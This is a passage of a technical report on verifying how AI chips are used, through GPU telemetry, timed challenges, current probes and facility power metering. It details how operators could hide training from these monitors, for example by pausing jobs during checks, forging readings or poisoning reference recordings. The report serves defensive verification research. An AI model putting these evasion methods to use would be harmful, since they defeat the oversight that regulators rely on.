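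Confidential computing further protects data by running the customer's program in a virtual machine that the server's owner can't look into, and it extends this protection to the GPU. On Hopper, the GPU generation that includes the H100, NVIDIA supports a mode that assigns one GPU to each protected virtual machine and encrypts data travelling between them. A verifier could in principle run its own monitoring program in such a virtual machine, where the operator couldn't alter it. Monfared and colleagues think the mode offers basic protection for telemetry but doesn't guarantee an account of how the chip's resources were used.

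Confidential computing mode also removes some of the readings a verifier would want. NVIDIA disables the H100's hardware performance counters in this mode to stop anyone using them to spy on the protected work, and the disabled counters presumably include tensor activity. Basic readings such as power and temperature seem to remain available, because NVIDIA advised turning off telemetry in confidential computing after the Energon attack, which would have been unnecessary if the mode already blocked them. Researchers have also broken similar secure enclaves many times, and NVIDIA doesn't claim to protect against advanced physical attacks.

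### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already runs a free service, Fleet Intelligence, that collects GPU readings from many operators. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 as optional software that customers would install themselves, and made it generally available in 2026. It is meant for maintenance, such as finding failing parts, overheating and idle chips. An agent on each server reads the GPU's figures and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud, where the operator can view its whole fleet on a dashboard.

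The agent collects many more counters than the nine in Rahman and Tajdari's study. It records SM activity, tensor activity, memory activity, cumulative energy, and the bytes sent and received over NVLink, which their counters missed. It also records separately how busy the tensor cores were with integer, half-precision and double-precision work. This would reduce one of the largest errors in estimating operations, because the verifier would have evidence about the number format instead of relying on the operator's claim. The readings include each GPU's serial number, so the verifier could match the readings to the chips in a job declaration.

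NVIDIA's *Architecture*, a guide to how the agent works, shows it running directly on the server and getting its readings through DCGM and NVML, where they are easiest to forge. The agent stores the readings in a local database before sending them. The operator installs the agent with administrator rights and can stop it at any time. NVIDIA tells operators to stop it when they want to shrink the database, so a gap in the readings can have an innocent cause. The agent's code is public, which lets customers check what it sends, but an operator could also use the code to build an agent that sends something else.

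Fleet Intelligence includes the attestation procedure described above. NVIDIA runs the check once a day or on demand and shows the result next to the telemetry. But the GPU signs only the integrity evidence, not the telemetry, so an operator could pass the check and still send invented utilisation figures. The check also works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the two newest generations, and only when confidential-computing mode is off. The 4,000 H100s in the earlier example could send telemetry but couldn't attest to their firmware through this service.

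For most of 2026, operators could choose whether to take part. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA said it would require the service for all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). NVIDIA said the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company has checked this figure, and that NVIDIA gave no start date and no list of the chips the requirement covers.

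According to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*, neoclouds will have to disclose where their products are for audits by the US government. The requirement is meant to catch smuggling, and the announcement doesn't cover how much the chips compute. However, the software agent that NVIDIA wants on these machines can also collect utilisation readings, so a regulator that later wanted them could build on that software.

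### Proposals for trustworthy hardware

Rahman and Tajdari call for a tamper-resistant read path, a telemetry channel that the hardware signs, and secure boot for the monitoring software to prevent an operator from forging the readings their classifier uses. These are close to the requirements listed above, and attestation on current GPUs meets only some of them.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses how chip makers could supply components including secure meters, counters that can only go up, real-time clocks, secure memory, tamper-proofing and a secure power source. The report grew out of an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. A secure meter and a counter that can only go up would give the verifier a running total that the server could not reset. With a protected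 clock and power source, the chip could also date its readings correctly after the operator had cut the electricity.

O'Gara and colleagues want such hardware to report chosen facts about a job, such as the amount of compute used in training, while keeping the model and data secret. They also propose encrypted connections between chips, which could show how many worked together and, if a rule required it, limit the number. Another option is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. An operator can gain by withholding reports from a chip that only reports its use, but a chip that needs a new licence stops working without one. A licence for a fixed number of operations would still need a trustworthy meter to count them.

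None of this is a finished design. O'Gara and colleagues say tamper resistance is essential and still needs research, because the attacker might be a state with the chip in its own laboratory. They also list cost, disruption to operations and the time needed for large-scale deployment as considerations for every mechanism. They argue that research can't wait until a policy requires the hardware, because changes to chips take a long time to reach production. Chips already in data centres would still lack that hardware.

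It is also unclear whether chip makers would want to build these features. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a company could benefit commercially by checking whether customers were using gaming GPUs for large-scale AI training in breach of its terms, and that it might be able to sell to more countries if governments could see how the chips were used. However, when NVIDIA announced its monitoring service, it assured customers that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. A chip that stops working without a licence would be hard to reconcile with that assurance.

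Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed a more ambitious design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). A separate "guarantee processor" would monitor the AI chip, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. The design would be open source, so rival states could inspect it instead of relying on one company's closed firmware, and they could update it as the rules changed. Each side would still have to check that the manufactured processor matched the published design and that the enclosure was secure. Petrie and colleagues call the project technically challenging.

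### Timed challenges

Monfared and colleagues try to do without trusted counters. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and measures, on its own clock, how long the correct answer takes. If other work is competing for the same part of the chip, the answer comes late. They developed four tests, each loading a different part.

The first is a hash search, in which the GPU has to find an input whose hash is below a target value. The only known way is to try inputs until one works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/p attempts on average. Search times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the verifier's average time is still uncertain by about 10% after 100 puzzles. Reducing that to 5% takes 400 puzzles. The hash function also uses a megabyte of memory per thread, so the search occupies memory as well as processing cores.

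In the delay test, the GPU repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large fixed number. Each squaring depends on the previous result, so adding cores can't speed up a chain of squarings, although a GPU can work on many chains at once. Solving times vary much less than in the hash search.

The matrix test uses the tensor cores, so it is the test closest to real AI work. The GPU multiplies two matrices, A and B, that the verifier generates from a fresh random value. To check the answer, C, without repeating the multiplication, the verifier picks a vector v of random zeros and ones and tests whether A(Bv) = Cv, allowing for rounding. A wrong answer passes this check at most half the time, so it passes five rounds, each with a new random vector, at most 1 time in 32. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the five rounds take about 1/270 as many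 operations as the multiplication.

The memory test checks whether a large block of random data is still in the GPU's own memory. The verifier places the block there and later sends a nonce at an unpredictable moment. To answer, the GPU has to read the block in a random order that depends on the nonce. If the operator has moved the block to the server's memory to make room for another job, the GPU has to fetch it over the much slower PCIe connection. Fetching a 40-gigabyte block at 64 gigabytes per second takes about 0.6 seconds, far more than the usual variation in network delay.

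Monfared and colleagues compare the four tests as follows:

| Test | Part of the GPU under pressure | Time to detect other work | Power cost | Difficulty of having another machine answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search | General-purpose cores and memory | Long, needs many samples | Continuous | High |
| Delay | General-purpose cores | Medium | Continuous | Medium |
| Matrix | Tensor cores | Long, needs many samples | High | Medium |
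| Memory | Main memory | Short | Only during a check | High |

The "medium" for the matrix test is doubtful, since the same paper elsewhere describes its resistance to outsourcing as very high.

The hash search ran on an NVIDIA T4, a small and fairly old data-centre GPU. Solution times for 1,000 puzzles followed the expected exponential distribution. A further test ran 300 puzzles in each of three situations: with no other work on the chip, next to a small language model that used about 2 gigabytes of memory, and next to a larger one that used about 9 gigabytes. The small model delayed the answers moderately and the larger one more. In the delay test, 256 parallel chains gave closely clustered times that rose almost in proportion to the number of squarings. These results show that other work on the chip affects the timing. However, the competing jobs were all inference, and an operator trying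 to hide a job would not simply leave it running.

The probes still run on the operator's machine, and the operator decides what else runs there and when. It could pause a hidden training job whenever a puzzle arrived, answer as quickly as an idle chip would, and then resume. The job would lose only the time the puzzles took. Continuous puzzles would leave no gaps for the job to run in, but they would take as much capacity from legitimate work as from hidden work. If they occupied half of each chip, the 10,000-GPU cluster would lose the equivalent of 5,000 GPUs. That might be acceptable for chips that are supposed to be idle, although it would be cheaper to switch those off and watch the power meter.

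A late answer is also ambiguous, because declared work such as serving a chatbot can delay the chip's response. The verifier would have to know how much delay that work causes before attributing any to something else. Monfared and colleagues describe their tests as "heuristic indicators of usage", not as proofs.

The memory test is harder to evade by pausing, because the operator can't bring back a large block of data instantly. In the experiments, the wait before each check was random, up to 120 seconds. If an operator used the block's space for ten seconds after every check and then put the data back, the next check would arrive within those ten seconds one time in twelve. With about 60 checks an hour, the chance of catching the operator within the hour would be over 99%. But the test protects only the memory that the block fills, and the verifier can't fill the memory that the declared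 job needs.

The operator could also have a different GPU solve the puzzle. Monfared and colleagues make this harder by building into the puzzle small rounding differences that are characteristic of each GPU model. They accept that a second GPU of the same model would still give the right answer, but this is a serious gap for compute accounting. The verifier could challenge all the registered chips at once, so that none was free to answer for another, but an unregistered chip of the same model could still stand in for one of them.

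### The privacy cost of detailed readings

Better readings also reveal more about the operator. Tensor activity and NVLink traffic from a whole cluster could show when a large training run began and ended and how many chips it used, which a competitor would like to know. Fleet Intelligence also collects the servers' names and their public and private network addresses. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, data is stored for 365 days by default, and the customer can change this period. O'Gara and colleagues worry about governments as well as competitors, because such hardware could be used for surveillance if it is carelessly designed.

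NVIDIA's answer is to make the agent transparent. The agent can't change the server's settings, and customers can read its code and write a sample of its output to a local file to see what it would send. NVIDIA (2026) also offers an offline mode that keeps all the data in local files. Inspecting the code and output tells an operator what it is sharing, but the data still reveals just as much to the recipient.

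Another reply is to report less. To enforce a compute threshold, a verifier might need only one signed total per chip per day, which would hide most of the detail about individual jobs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would not work on such a total, because it depends on how the readings change from second to second.

The detailed readings could instead stay on the operator's premises, in a sealed computer that runs the classifier and releases only the result. Cankaya's design handles re-execution similarly. But the operator would want to inspect the program first, to make sure it leaked nothing else, and would then know how the classifier worked. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the family of disguises that most often escaped detection was designed with that knowledge.

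## Experiments with current probes on single GPUs

A current probe on the GPU's supply cables avoids the problem of forged counter readings if the verifier owns the probe and its recorder. An operator can then change the recording only by tampering with the equipment or changing what the GPU does.

Two laboratory studies from 2026 each tested current probes on a single NVIDIA H200 NVL that the company Amodo Design hosts for security research. The H200 NVL is a data-centre GPU on a plug-in card, and NVIDIA lists its maximum power as 600 watts. In September, Gargiulo and Kulp asked whether the GPU was training a model. In November, Kimpson asked whether it was doing the work its operator had declared. If a GPU mines cryptocurrency while its operator declares a chatbot service, a check of the declaration should raise an alarm, but a training detector should not.

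### Is the GPU training a model?

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings at about 10 million readings a second (10 MHz). The recordings covered seventeen openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and twenty-five non-AI workloads.

| Work on the GPU | What it involves | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Forward passes only | 170 |
| Full fine-tuning | Further training that adjusts all the weights of a finished model | 170 |
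| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | Further training that adjusts only a small set of added weights | 170 |
| Gradient accumulation | Training that processes several batches before each optimiser update | 170 |
| Non-AI | Sorting, Fourier transforms, copying data, an idle GPU and others | 250 |

They calculated 30 figures from each recording. Most describe how the signal is spread across fast and slow fluctuations, and the rest how its strength rises and falls over time. None depends on the absolute strength of the current. A random forest then classified each recording in two stages, first as AI or other work, and then, if it was AI, as training or inference.

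The forest correctly classified 97% of recordings of models it had not seen during its own training. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time, because 510 of the 930 recordings were of training. The forest's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false positives, averaged 0.955 over the three categories.

The inference recordings contain only prefill-type work, with no decoding. Gargiulo and Kulp gave inference the same batch size as training, so the two differed only in the backward pass and the optimiser update. This makes them harder to tell apart than training and decoding, a comparison they did not test. Each recording also contains a single job running in a loop, and every training recording includes at least one complete update. A verifier monitoring a GPU in ordinary use could not count on either condition.

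The probe doesn't need to take readings as fast as the one in the experiment. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the recordings to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still 95%, although it fell to 92% at one of the rates in between. At two bytes per reading, the original rate produces about 20 megabytes per GPU every second, or 200 gigabytes a second for 10,000 GPUs. The lowest rate would produce less than one gigabyte a second for the same 10,000 GPUs. However, Gargiulo and Kulp tested the lower rates only on undisguised work.

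### Why the optimiser update stands out

The probe's signal stays fairly level during the forward and backward passes, then weakens briefly when the optimiser update lowers the power draw. The signal's mix of frequencies also changes during the update. Almost all of the signal in every phase lies below 20 kHz, and the phases differ most clearly below 200 Hz.

Gargiulo and Kulp measure the drop as

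dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median over the recording)

where both quantities refer to the strength of the signal. A steady signal gives a value near 0. A value of 0.7 means that the signal briefly fell to less than a third of its usual strength.

Idle moments also produce dips, so depth alone isn't enough to identify an update. When the GPU is idle, the probe picks up mostly high-frequency noise and a 500 kHz tone, whereas during an update the signal is mostly low-frequency. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore also require more than half of the signal's power during the dip to be below 10 kHz.

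### Results when the operator disguises training

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of making training look like inference. They recorded each one ten times on each of the seventeen models, which added 680 recordings. The table shows how much of the training the forest detected, with 95% statistical intervals across the models.

| Disguise | Forest trained on undisguised work only | Forest also trained on the other three disguises | Forest trained on all four disguises, tested on a new model |
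|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| 4 | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| 4, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The middle column matters most because it shows how the forest performed on a disguise it had not seen. Detection was at least 99% for three disguises and 48–88% for the fourth. New models reduced detection less than new disguises did, which suggests that a verifier should focus on collecting varied disguises.

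The forest classifies each recording from 30 figures that cover the whole five seconds, so a brief event hardly changes them. The added rule searches for the optimiser update directly, using the dip depth and the frequency condition. If it finds such a dip in a recording the forest labelled as inference, it changes the label to training. This raised detection of the fourth disguise to at least 98%.

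That figure doesn't show how the rule would perform against a new disguise, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for this one. They also set its threshold at the lowest value that caused no additional false alarms on the undisguised recordings, so it could not have added any there. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested the rule on others, it did add some false alarms.

The counter-based classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* detected a similar disguise, its hardest case, 43% of the time. The probe's forest alone was not clearly better, though the percentages aren't strictly comparable because the hardware and models differ. Most of the improvement came from the rule, which depends on a dip so short that one reading per second would usually miss it.

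Disguising the work also slowed it down. In the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp list slowdowns, training lost 28% to 69% of its normal speed, so a hidden run would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. They warn that they explored only a few disguises and that finer adjustments might work better.

### Is the GPU doing the declared work?

Such a classifier depends on examples that the verifier has produced or anticipated. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected this to be a problem for verification between rival states. The operator might use models, software or even chip designs that differ from those in the examples, and would have the skill to imitate permitted work.

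One proposal is to give inspectors temporary access to the operator's code. While they can confirm that the chips are running a permitted job, they record the job's power draw or another external signal. After their access ends, they check only that the signal stays close to the recording. An operator who wants to hide training then has to reproduce that particular pattern, which is harder than making the signal look unlike training.

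Temporary access still exposes secrets, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site and accept limits on contact with their home country for a while. The operator could at least keep its users' data private, because the inspectors could make their recordings with harmless questions. Answering questions about sport should produce much the same power readings as answering questions about cybersecurity. The inspectors would have to return whenever the operator introduced a type of work with a new power pattern. Baker and colleagues proposed recording permitted work on the verifier's own hardware instead, but those recordings would have to match ones from the operator's chips.

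Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tested this idea with sensors outside the chip, so he ran one. His signature check works as follows:

1. **Record the declared work.** In the experiment, the declared work was decoding, prefill and an idle GPU. Kimpson divided the recordings into 680 windows of five seconds and calculated 25 figures for each, adapted from those of Gargiulo and Kulp.
2. **Fit a model to it.** An isolation forest splits the windows again and again at random values of these figures. A window that differs from the rest ends up alone after only a few splits, so it gets a high score.
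3. **Set a threshold on separate recordings.** Kimpson scored 340 further windows of decoding and idle time from another day. He set the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceeded, which was 0.629.
4. **Monitor the GPU.** Every second, the program scores the latest five seconds. An alarm starts when 3 of 5 consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and ends after five in a row that don't.

The reference consists of the recordings from the first and third steps, which contain no training and no disguises. An alarm requires three high scores, so a single odd window doesn't set one off.

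Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs, at about 200,000 readings a second. All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million parameters. The long recordings let him test what would happen if an operator trained for a few seconds or minutes in the middle of declared work. He could not have tested this with separate five-second recordings.

### Detection and false alarms

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows in each of five groups of disguises. Kimpson measured this on recordings from the development phase, so the results from a separate test day are stronger evidence. On that day, 192 episodes of training were hidden among declared inference, each lasting between 5.1 seconds and four minutes. Kimpson excluded four episodes that the recording had cut short, and the monitor detected all of the remaining 188.

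The median delay from the first training step to the alarm was 3.0 seconds, close to the minimum for a rule that needs three windows at one-second intervals. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began. Kimpson counted those episodes as detected because the monitor flagged few of the windows between episodes, and he calculated the delay from the other episodes.

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised no alarms during declared decoding, which lasted only 0.475 hours (about 28 minutes). Such a short test is statistically compatible with as many as 6.3 false alarms an hour, or about 150 a day on one GPU. The test day included no declared prefill. A verifier would need much longer recordings of a busy service to estimate alarm rates across a fleet.

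Changing the settings made little difference. Kimpson varied the share of threshold windows that may exceed the threshold from 1% to 10%, and separately tried alarm rules from 2 of 3 windows to 5 of 5. In every case the monitor detected all 188 episodes, with at most two alarms on decoding and four on idle time.

But the margin is small. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while hidden training, open training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The lowest score in the hidden run closest to declared work was 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the two recordings that set the threshold, the threshold ranged from 0.545 to 0.641, at most only 0.017 below that score. Other recordings of honest work might have produced a threshold high enough to miss part of that run.

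### When the reference fails

Kimpson tested what happens when some of the reference recordings are missing or in the wrong place:

| Work used to fit the model | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden training on the test day | Declared work on the test day | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding, prefill, idle | Decoding, idle | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
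| Decoding | Decoding | Alarm already on at the start of 164 episodes | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Visible |
| Decoding | Decoding, idle | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |

Suppose an operator declares decoding, prefill and idle time, but the inspectors record only decoding as the reference. The monitor then signals an alarm almost constantly while the GPU is idle. It is useless in this state, but the verifier can see that something is wrong and add the missing recordings to the reference. Kimpson calls this a "loud" failure.

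The failure becomes silent if idle time is missing from the model's training data but present in the recordings used to set the threshold. An idle GPU still gets a high anomaly score, which raises the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. The monitor never raises an alarm, so the verifier can't tell it from one that works. The higher threshold also hides the omission of prefill from the training data, because prefill no longer causes an alarm.

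An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by running training during the reference recordings. The threshold is the score that 5% of the reference windows exceed, so it shifts sharply once about 5% of them contain training. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training (a minute and a half) to the 340 reference windows, the detection rate for the hidden run closest to declared work fell from 100% to zero.

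Corrupting the data used to fit the model had a less uniform effect. When 7% of the windows contained training, the check no longer flagged any full fine-tuning, but it still flagged all LoRA training. The hidden run closest to declared work went completely undetected only when about 60% of the windows contained training.

### Safeguards for the recordings

The most important precaution is for inspectors to witness the recordings, so that the operator can't train a model while the verifier makes them. This also applies to the recordings that set the threshold, where a little training does the most damage. The inspectors need a way to know what the GPU is running, such as the temporary code access that Scher and Thiergart proposed. Kimpson compares the problem to verifying nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is proving that the template itself is authentic.

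The recordings should also span several sessions. In a small test, Kimpson built a reference from four minutes of decoding on a single day. With this reference, the check flagged 29% of the decoding windows from other days and 11% of the remaining windows from the same run. With the full reference, from several days, it flagged only 5 of 850 decoding windows, each the first of its run. Idle time varied more, with the check flagging 9% of it on one day and 0.1% on the day before.

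Before relying on the monitor, the verifier should test it with declared work that isn't in the reference recordings. An alarm may mean that the reference is missing some kind of declared work. One model can cover several kinds of work, but it needs recordings of each. Kimpson's check flagged every prefill window when he left prefill out of the reference and 1 of 170 when he included it, although he had used those 170 windows to fit the model.

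The verifier should also run some training deliberately to check that the monitor flags it. Ordinary training is enough to expose the silent failure in the table, because that monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows, while the working one flagged them all. But it is too easy a test to expose a corrupted threshold. After Kimpson added the 18 training windows, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the hidden run completely. The control tests therefore have to resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training might. This means the verifier needs examples of disguised training to test the signature check, even though the check can operate without them.

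### What an alarm means

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier raises an alarm when it detects a pattern like those of known training. An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the GPU did something unlike the declared work. His monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time on undeclared non-AI work, while a training classifier he built for comparison raised no alarm. A higher score from the monitor doesn't make training more likely either, because training and non-AI work score in the same range.

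The check also flagged a run that carried out the training calculations but discarded every update, leaving the model unchanged. An alarm therefore can't prove that the operator has produced a new model. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but may have an innocent explanation, such as an error or a necessary change of plan.

The classifier is the more direct test for a rule that bans only training. The signature check suits an agreement that requires operators to declare all work, because any undeclared work then breaks the agreement, whether or not it involves training. The signature check could also be used where some training is allowed, if the reference includes the permitted training. But the verifier would have to show that forbidden training looks different from permitted training, and Kimpson did not test this.

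The two methods can also give contradictory answers about honest work. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published recordings and applied them to his own. The table shows the percentage of windows that each version labelled as training:

| Kimpson's recordings | Version trained on undisguised work | Version also trained on disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Declared decoding | 0% | 0% |
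| Declared prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Two runs with training hidden beside inference | 100% | 100% |
| The hidden run closest to declared work | 0% | 100% |

The version trained on disguises caught all the hidden training but also labelled every window of declared prefill as training, whereas Kimpson's own check accepted nearly all of the same prefill. The other version classified most of the prefill correctly but missed one hidden run entirely. A verifier could not tell in advance from the classifiers which mistake to expect. Answering any chatbot prompt involves prefill, so the more sensitive version might falsely flag any honest chatbot operator for hidden training.

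Gargiulo and Kulp's disguised recordings are designed to imitate inference, so a classifier that learns to label them as training may also mislabel some real inference. The rebuilt classifier was also less accurate than the original, at 91% instead of 97% on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings. Its lower sampling rate doesn't fully explain the gap, because Gargiulo and Kulp got about 95–96% at similar rates. Some of the conflict may therefore come from differences in equipment and calculation.

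This result doesn't prove that signature checks are better in general. A classifier that Kimpson trained on his own recordings, including the declared prefill, flagged only 4% of that prefill and nearly matched the signature check on hidden training. Both methods work well when their examples cover the declared work but are unreliable otherwise.

### From one card to a data centre

Neither study shows that its results hold on a second GPU. Kimpson's model is also tiny for the hardware. Its 16-bit weights take up about a third of a gigabyte, and an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. His declared work came from that one model, while a real operator may serve many models under changing load. He did not test how much recording such a workload would require.

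Time scales would change too. For Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, Scher and Thiergart use a figure of 6.2 seconds per training step. About a fifth of five-second windows would then contain no complete optimiser update. Longer windows would solve this, but they would delay the alarm and give a brief event less weight.

Kimpson didn't adapt his hidden training to evade his detector, and his recordings don't include the type of disguise that gave Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble. An operator who knew the threshold could adjust the training until its score fell below it. Because the gap Kimpson measured was so small, testing against such an operator would be the most informative experiment on whether the method can withstand a determined opponent.

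The probe measures the current in the GPU's supply cables but not the current that the card draws through its slot. Kimpson's recorder also had no filter to remove very fast changes, so these can appear in the data as slower ones. This added at most 0.32% to the signal's variation during training, but when the GPU was idle, the false variation could be up to 13 times as large as the real variation. Idle recordings help set the threshold, so a different recorder might change it.

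Neither study covers the version of the H200 that NVIDIA sells as a module, which plugs directly into a circuit board and has no supply cable of its own to clamp a probe around. Kimpson did not test one probe on several GPUs at once, which would reduce the number of sensors but mix the GPUs' signals. Whole facilities have so far been studied only in a simulation, in which Kimpson and colleagues also set the alarm threshold on declared work.

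A project page on the research-funding website Manifund, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, describes Rahman's plan to extend the work to other cards, using a test rig with six RTX 3090s, which are consumer GPUs. The rig would combine a current probe with a thermal camera, microphones, and temperature and magnetic sensors. The budget lists the probe at $150, so one for each GPU in a 10,000-chip cluster would cost $1.5 million, not counting the recorders and the people needed to install and guard the equipment.

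## Power metering for a whole facility

A verifier can meter a building's electricity supply without opening any servers, but the readings are much coarser than those from a probe on each GPU. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether such readings could be used to detect a large training run. Their program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of simulated readings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without such a run. Nobody has yet repeated the test with a meter at a real data centre.

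### What reaches the building feed

A facility meter measures the total power draw, which helps the verifier if the GPUs' draw rises and falls together. If each of 10,000 GPUs varies its draw by 300 watts, the total varies by 3 megawatts when they move together, but by only about 30 kilowatts (300 watts times the square root of 10,000) when they vary independently, because most of the variation cancels out. The GPUs in a large training run do move together, whereas separate batches of inference don't need to be linked, as Scher and Thiergart point out.

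Very fast changes in power draw don't reach the building feed. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that a server's power-regulating circuits smooth out events shorter than a millisecond, but that ordinary data-centre equipment isn't designed to smooth swings lasting seconds.

Slow sampling removes more detail. A meter needs at least two readings per cycle, so one that takes ten readings a second can only capture cycles slower than five per second, or 5 hertz (Hz). It would miss most of the differences between training phases that the current probes on the H200 picked up at frequencies up to 200 Hz. It would still record the slow alternation between computing and communicating. Jensen and colleagues estimate that a training job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while communicating.

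### Why the training cycle drifts

The spectrum of a power recording shows how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency. A perfectly regular cycle produces a narrow peak, or "line". Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, placed this line near 1 Hz because grid monitoring reports had linked AI data centres to oscillations at about that frequency. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training power from Ko and Zhu. Real training can also produce faster fluctuations within the slow cycle. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes ripples of 5 to 30 Hz during the high-power phase, which a slow meter would miss.

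The line moves over time. Each training step has to wait for the slowest GPU, so a single slow part delays thousands of others. Some slowdowns last for a whole job. Overheated GPUs and congested network links can reduce the speed by tens of per cent for tens of seconds to hours, and daily temperature changes shift it by another 1–2%. Power management can also slow training. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs, where limiting the power of even one GPU can slow the entire job.

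A test for a sharp peak at one frequency will often fail, because a drifting cycle spreads its energy over many frequencies.

### Following a moving frequency

Each simulated recording lasts five minutes, with 20 readings a second. In every recording, one large job uses 90% of the computing power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. The verifier has to decide whether the large job is training or inference.

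Kimpson and colleagues borrowed their tracking method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, where a faint tone also wanders in frequency. It works like this:

1. Cut the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Divide each value by the frame's median and take the natural logarithm. The result, called the contrast, shows how far a frequency stands out.
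4. Find the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency per frame. The path gains the contrast of every frequency it passes through and loses one point for each step to a neighbouring frequency.
5. Raise an alarm if the path's score is above a threshold.

The score is

V = (total contrast along the path − number of frequency steps) / number of frames

Moving one step is worthwhile only if it adds more than one point of contrast, which corresponds to a fluctuation about 2.7 times as strong. A slowly drifting training cycle is strong enough to justify these steps. With inference, the best path only connects random peaks, and in one example it scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

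The tracker detected every training run when the cycle's frequency drifted with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A conventional test for a fixed frequency detected 98% without drift, but only 59% at 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues expect drift from honest operation to be mostly at the low end of this range, so the 96% detection rate is close to a worst case for an operator who isn't hiding anything.

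A better method could also gain little on this data. A theoretical test given the exact average spectrum of both kinds of recording detected every run, which is at most four percentage points better than the tracker. The false-alarm rate is less certain because it is based on allowing two false alarms in only 200 simulated recordings, so the true rate could easily be 2% or 3%.

The simulations don't show how small a training run the tracker can detect. If an operator with 10,000 GPUs trained on 1,000 of them and served a chatbot on the rest, the tracker might miss the training run. In a separate test, three other classification rules all recognised a training run, but that run made up half of the metered load.

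### The meter this requires

The tracker needs at least two power readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second and was no better than chance with one every two seconds.

Averaging matters because it flattens the cycle. If each reading is the mean over τ seconds, a cycle of frequency f keeps the following fraction of its size:

|sin(π · f · τ) / (π · f · τ)|

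For a 1 Hz cycle, half-second averaging keeps 64% and the tracker still detects 94% of runs. One-second averaging covers exactly one full cycle, so the high and low phases cancel and nothing is left. Detection fell to 32% with one-second averaging, even at 20 readings a second. (It did not fall to zero because the cycle isn't always exactly 1 Hz.)

Two readings a second is a bare minimum. At that rate, any cycle faster than 1 Hz appears in the record as a slower one, and the tracker detects this false cycle. Many meters filter out false cycles, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range. A verifier could avoid the problem at little extra cost by specifying five or ten readings a second.

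Existing equipment often fails this test. At Meta's site, the power supplies in each rack report a one-second running average, which the monitoring system logs only every few seconds. Even if the operator reported these figures honestly, they would show almost nothing of a 1 Hz cycle. Utility billing meters are even less useful because they usually store one total for every 15 or 30 minutes. Faster instruments exist. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) describes monitoring a supercomputer rack with one that recorded 120 values a second.

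### When the operator disguises training

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways an operator might disguise training from the meter, across 46 settings. The tracker still detected training in at least 95% of recordings at 43 of the settings. One disguise worked much better than the others, and its strongest form hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings.

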